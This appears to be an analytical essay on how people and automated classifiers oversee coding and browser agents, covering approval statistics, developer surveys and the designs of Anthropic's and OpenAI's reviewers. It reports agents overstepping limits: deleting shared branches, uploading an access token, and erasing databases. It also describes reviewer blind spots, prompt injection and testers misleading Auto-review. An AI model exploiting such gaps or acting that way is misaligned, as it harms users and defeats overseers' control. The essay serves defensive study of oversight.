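The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are careful. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and five are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse those five and approve 99.5%, which is higher than the actual rate of 97%. Someone who refused 30 requests at random would match the actual rate but probably let all five dangerous ones through. The experiment in which testers blocked only 13.6% of planted commands is much better evidence of inattention.

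The rate also leaves out actions that users have chosen not to be asked about. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line program had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which is nearly as permissive as allowing every command. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

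So a quarter of sessions contributed few or no prompts to the 97%. If the people who bypass prompts are those who find them most tiresome, the remaining users may be more attentive than average. Some of the sessions without prompts may have been safe, since Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends bypassing prompts only inside isolated containers or virtual machines. But Anthropic's usage figures don't show how many users followed that advice.

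The contrast between plans and prompts matters for browser agents because Anthropic has changed how its own agent asks for approval. In the newer side panel of Claude in Chrome, which runs as a Cowork session, users in manual mode no longer approve a plan, and Claude asks before each action instead. If people respond to these prompts as developers respond to prompts about commands, Anthropic has replaced a kind of approval that users often refuse with one they hardly ever refuse. Many users won't see either kind, because the newer panel starts in automatic mode.

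### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared the harm done in manually approved and automatically reviewed Claude Code sessions. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to having their data used for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity grade of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

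Harm of grade 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in the manually approved sessions at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

Neither figure is a rate of harm in ordinary use, because both cover only sessions the pipeline had flagged as suspicious. The way it flagged sessions could also explain the difference between the figures. For example, if Claude Code ran 10,000 sessions in each mode and ten in each did serious harm, the two modes would be equally safe. But if the pipeline flagged 159 of the manual sessions and 417 of the automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for automatic. Anthropic's article doesn't include the number of flagged sessions in each mode, so readers cannot rule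 this out.

Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode became the default only in August. Those who chose it in May and June may have been more experienced or given it different work. If users followed Anthropic's advice and reviewed high-stakes production changes themselves, manual sessions had more opportunities to damage a production database, the kind of harm rated 7.

Auto mode also did better than people in the tester experiment, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But the figures are weak evidence that switching to auto mode would cut a company's serious harm by more than half. Anthropic could estimate that effect by randomly assigning new users to one mode or the other and grading a random sample of all their sessions.

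### What developers report about their own checking

Surveys can capture what usage logs miss, such as whether someone read a prompt before clicking. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share for each kind of action ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside APIs or connected tools.

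Developers who carefully reviewed their agents' code were not much more careful about approving the agents' actions. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing code doesn't replace reviewing actions, because an agent can read a secret or delete data without leaving a trace in the code it delivers. Someone who checks only a finished expense claim has the same problem, since the claim won't show that the agent also opened a private message.

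Only 41 of the 203 developers (20%) logged or audited their agents' actions. If something went wrong, the rest would probably have to rely on whatever records the product kept by default.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, though they don't claim that one causes the other. Developers who inspected diffs, which show which lines of a file have changed, approved four kinds of action, including destructive commands, less casually.

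Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. In that group, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that careful checking defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

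In the same survey, however, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That habit works reasonably well with commands, where a word such as "delete" can alert the reader. A request to click at (724, 610) contains no such word, so the prompt's designer has to add one.

People may overstate their own diligence in such surveys. Neither group of researchers drew a random sample, so the percentages should not be generalized to all developers. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media and a paid survey service, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, bots and rushed responses. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), based on 1,100 responses from late April, found that 60% of respondents blocked agents from making unapproved system changes. That is close to the 63% of Wu and colleagues' respondents who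 required approval or warnings before risky actions. Both figures describe whether a control is in place, which is easier to report accurately than how attentively someone uses it.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits beforehand, planned the task with the agent and reviewed the result, but rarely watched the agent while it was working. The researchers suspect this was because the developers split their work into small tasks whose results they could check soon afterwards. When an agent went wrong midway, one developer found that correcting it seldom worked and that it was better to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

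In the later surveys, 57% of the people Wu and colleagues surveyed said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and 69.2% of those Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents. Habits may have changed in a year, but people can also interrupt an agent occasionally without following it closely. When Wu and colleagues asked why developers stepped in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 34% said the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

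Dhanorkar and colleagues also found that developers relied heavily on the agent's plan when reviewing its work, and treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. Developers who do this would miss any departure from the plan, such as a wrong role for Dana.

### How automated reviewers decide

Neither Anthropic's automated reviewer nor OpenAI's examines everything the agent does.

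Anthropic's auto mode allows actions classed as low-risk, such as reading files and editing them inside the project folder. A two-stage classifier checks the rest. The first stage is a quick yes-or-no filter that blocks doubtful cases. If it blocks an action, the same model reasons about the case before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%.

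The second look also lets some dangerous actions through. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the complete process missed about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

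The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot influence the classifier's decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, such as the text of web pages, because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. Without the explanations and results, the classifier cannot always distinguish details the agent looked up from details it made up. A separate detector scans the results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

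These figures come from an early version. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the environment, and its miss rate on synthetic attacks developed with the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%.

OpenAI's Auto-review starts from a sandbox. By default, Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run commands locally without network access. When it needs to do more, it submits a request, and a second Codex agent considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the result with a count based on OpenAI's internal use:

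| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| All actions | 10,000 |
| Stayed inside the sandbox, so Auto-review never saw them | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied | 7 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the user would have answered 720 prompts instead of three. This is good evidence that the automated reviewer saved labour, but not that it was accurate, because the count doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful or how many of the seven denied ones were harmless. Whether an automated reviewer approves 99% of requests or a person approves 97%, the approval rate alone doesn't show whether harmful actions were approved.

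OpenAI measured accuracy separately, on synthetic cases. Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When the test included injections that deleted or altered data, the denial rate for injections fell to 90.2%, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses minor. Their testers also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. A model hiding its intentions could also do harm inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not monitor.

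In OpenAI's count, the sandbox handled 93% of coding agents' actions, and a developer can usually discard a bad edit to a local file. A computer-use agent benefits less from a sandbox, which cannot undo changes on a website.

### What an automated reviewer sees when the agent clicks

Anthropic's automated reviewer now covers browser agents. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, a classifier compares actions such as opening a new website or entering text with the user's request, as in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* describes the same checks for the browser built into Claude's desktop app. On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

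Anthropic's accounts differ on how many browser actions the classifier reviews. The launch announcement and permissions guide both refer to every action. In *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, the check comes before "anything consequential", such as submitting a form, sending a message or downloading a file. In GitHub's sharing dialog, checking only consequential actions would be enough if the software recognized the ninth click as consequential and took account of the eighth, which sets Dana's role.

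A click gives the classifier much less information than a command. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* treats both clicks and screenshots as tool calls. If Anthropic applied its command-line design unchanged, the classifier would receive Sam's request and a left click at (724, 610), but no image, because a screenshot is the result of a tool call. The classifier could not distinguish the button that adds Dana from one that removes a colleague.

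In the browser, however, Anthropic's safety checks can examine the latest screenshot. This helps them interpret a click, but it may also expose them to text written by strangers, which Anthropic deliberately keeps from the command-line classifier. The launch announcement doesn't explain how Anthropic handles that risk, though it reports that almost no test attacks got past the combined defences. One screenshot may also provide too little information, because the label on GitHub's final button omits Dana's role.

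When an agent grants access by running a command, the command's text includes the role being granted. Auto mode's default rules block grants of repository permissions, and the classifier can compare that role with the user's request. Anthropic describes a case in which one of its employees asked Claude Code for read-only access to billing, Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and auto mode caught the mismatch.

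Anthropic describes different safeguards for agents that control the whole desktop. According to *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, no sandbox separates Claude from the user's applications. Claude asks for permission to use each application, and Anthropic's software scans for signs of prompt injection. The guide for the command-line program, *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, adds that Claude checks each action. Neither guide says that the auto mode classifier judges individual clicks, so users should not assume that it does.

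The command-line program places some useful limits on what Claude can do on the screen. Claude can look at browsers but not operate them with its general mouse and keyboard tool. It can click in terminals and code editors but not type, so it can't get around the rules on commands by typing them into another window. The prompt for approving a terminal includes a warning that approval is equivalent to giving shell access. OpenAI likewise stops Codex from using its screen control on terminal applications or on Codex itself. Such limits are still incomplete. For example, if Claude clicks a link in an approved email program, the link may open in Chrome even though the user has not approved Chrome. Anthropic can hide that window from Claude but can't prevent it from opening.

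In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer can also decide requests to access a new website. Permission to open GitHub, however, covers far more than one click there. According to the same guide, a user can override a denial for a single retry of exactly the same action, but the reviewer examines the retry and can still refuse it. Such an override is more precise for a command than it would be for a click, because the page may have changed.

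There is not enough evidence to apply the usage figures to these newer products. Anthropic says the data in its August article are specific to Claude Code. Its three announcements about browser use contain no figures on how often people approve, refuse or bypass requests in the browser, and at most include results from attack tests. Claude Code can operate a browser or desktop, so its statistics may include some screen actions, but Anthropic has not separated them from commands.

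### Incidents in ordinary software

A documented incident shows that a failure can happen but not how often it does, especially when the company that made the agent decides which incidents to publish. Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation carried out the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the incident is not evidence about everyday computer use.

Anthropic keeps a log of misbehaviour by agents inside the company. In one type of case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The limits on the agent's access had failed, because it had permission to delete shared branches for a job that may not have required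 it. A narrow tool would have prevented the loss if it could delete only local branches, but not if it accepted the name of any branch.

In another case, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. This was also a failure of limits, since the agent could read a credential and send it elsewhere. A coded interface would have prevented it if the harness had kept the token and added it to requests itself, as with the grant_read tool. The log also includes attempts to change the structure of a production database. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite a similar failure outside Anthropic, where an agent from the software company Replit erased databases. A read-only interface to the production data would have stopped both.

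The branch deletion was an ordinary text command that was easy to record and easy for an expert to read, but the agent could still do too much. These cases support the argument for narrow interfaces, but not the argument that screens are the main danger.

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California, alleging that Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, had entered customers' Amazon accounts to shop for them while presenting itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a customer should have the same access as the customer. In March 2026 the judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Comet's access, but an appeals court soon put that order on hold. Neither decision was a final ruling on Amazon's claims.

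Here it was the website operator that had difficulty overseeing the agent. Customers had asked Comet to shop for them, but Amazon said it could not reliably tell the agent from the customer, so it could not apply separate limits to the agent or establish afterwards which of them had placed an order. If Amazon had offered a narrow ordering API and Comet had used it, the key sent with each call would have identified Perplexity. But Amazon would first have had to agree to this, and Comet could still have gone through the website. Signed web requests would have identified the agent equally well while it continued to work through the screen.
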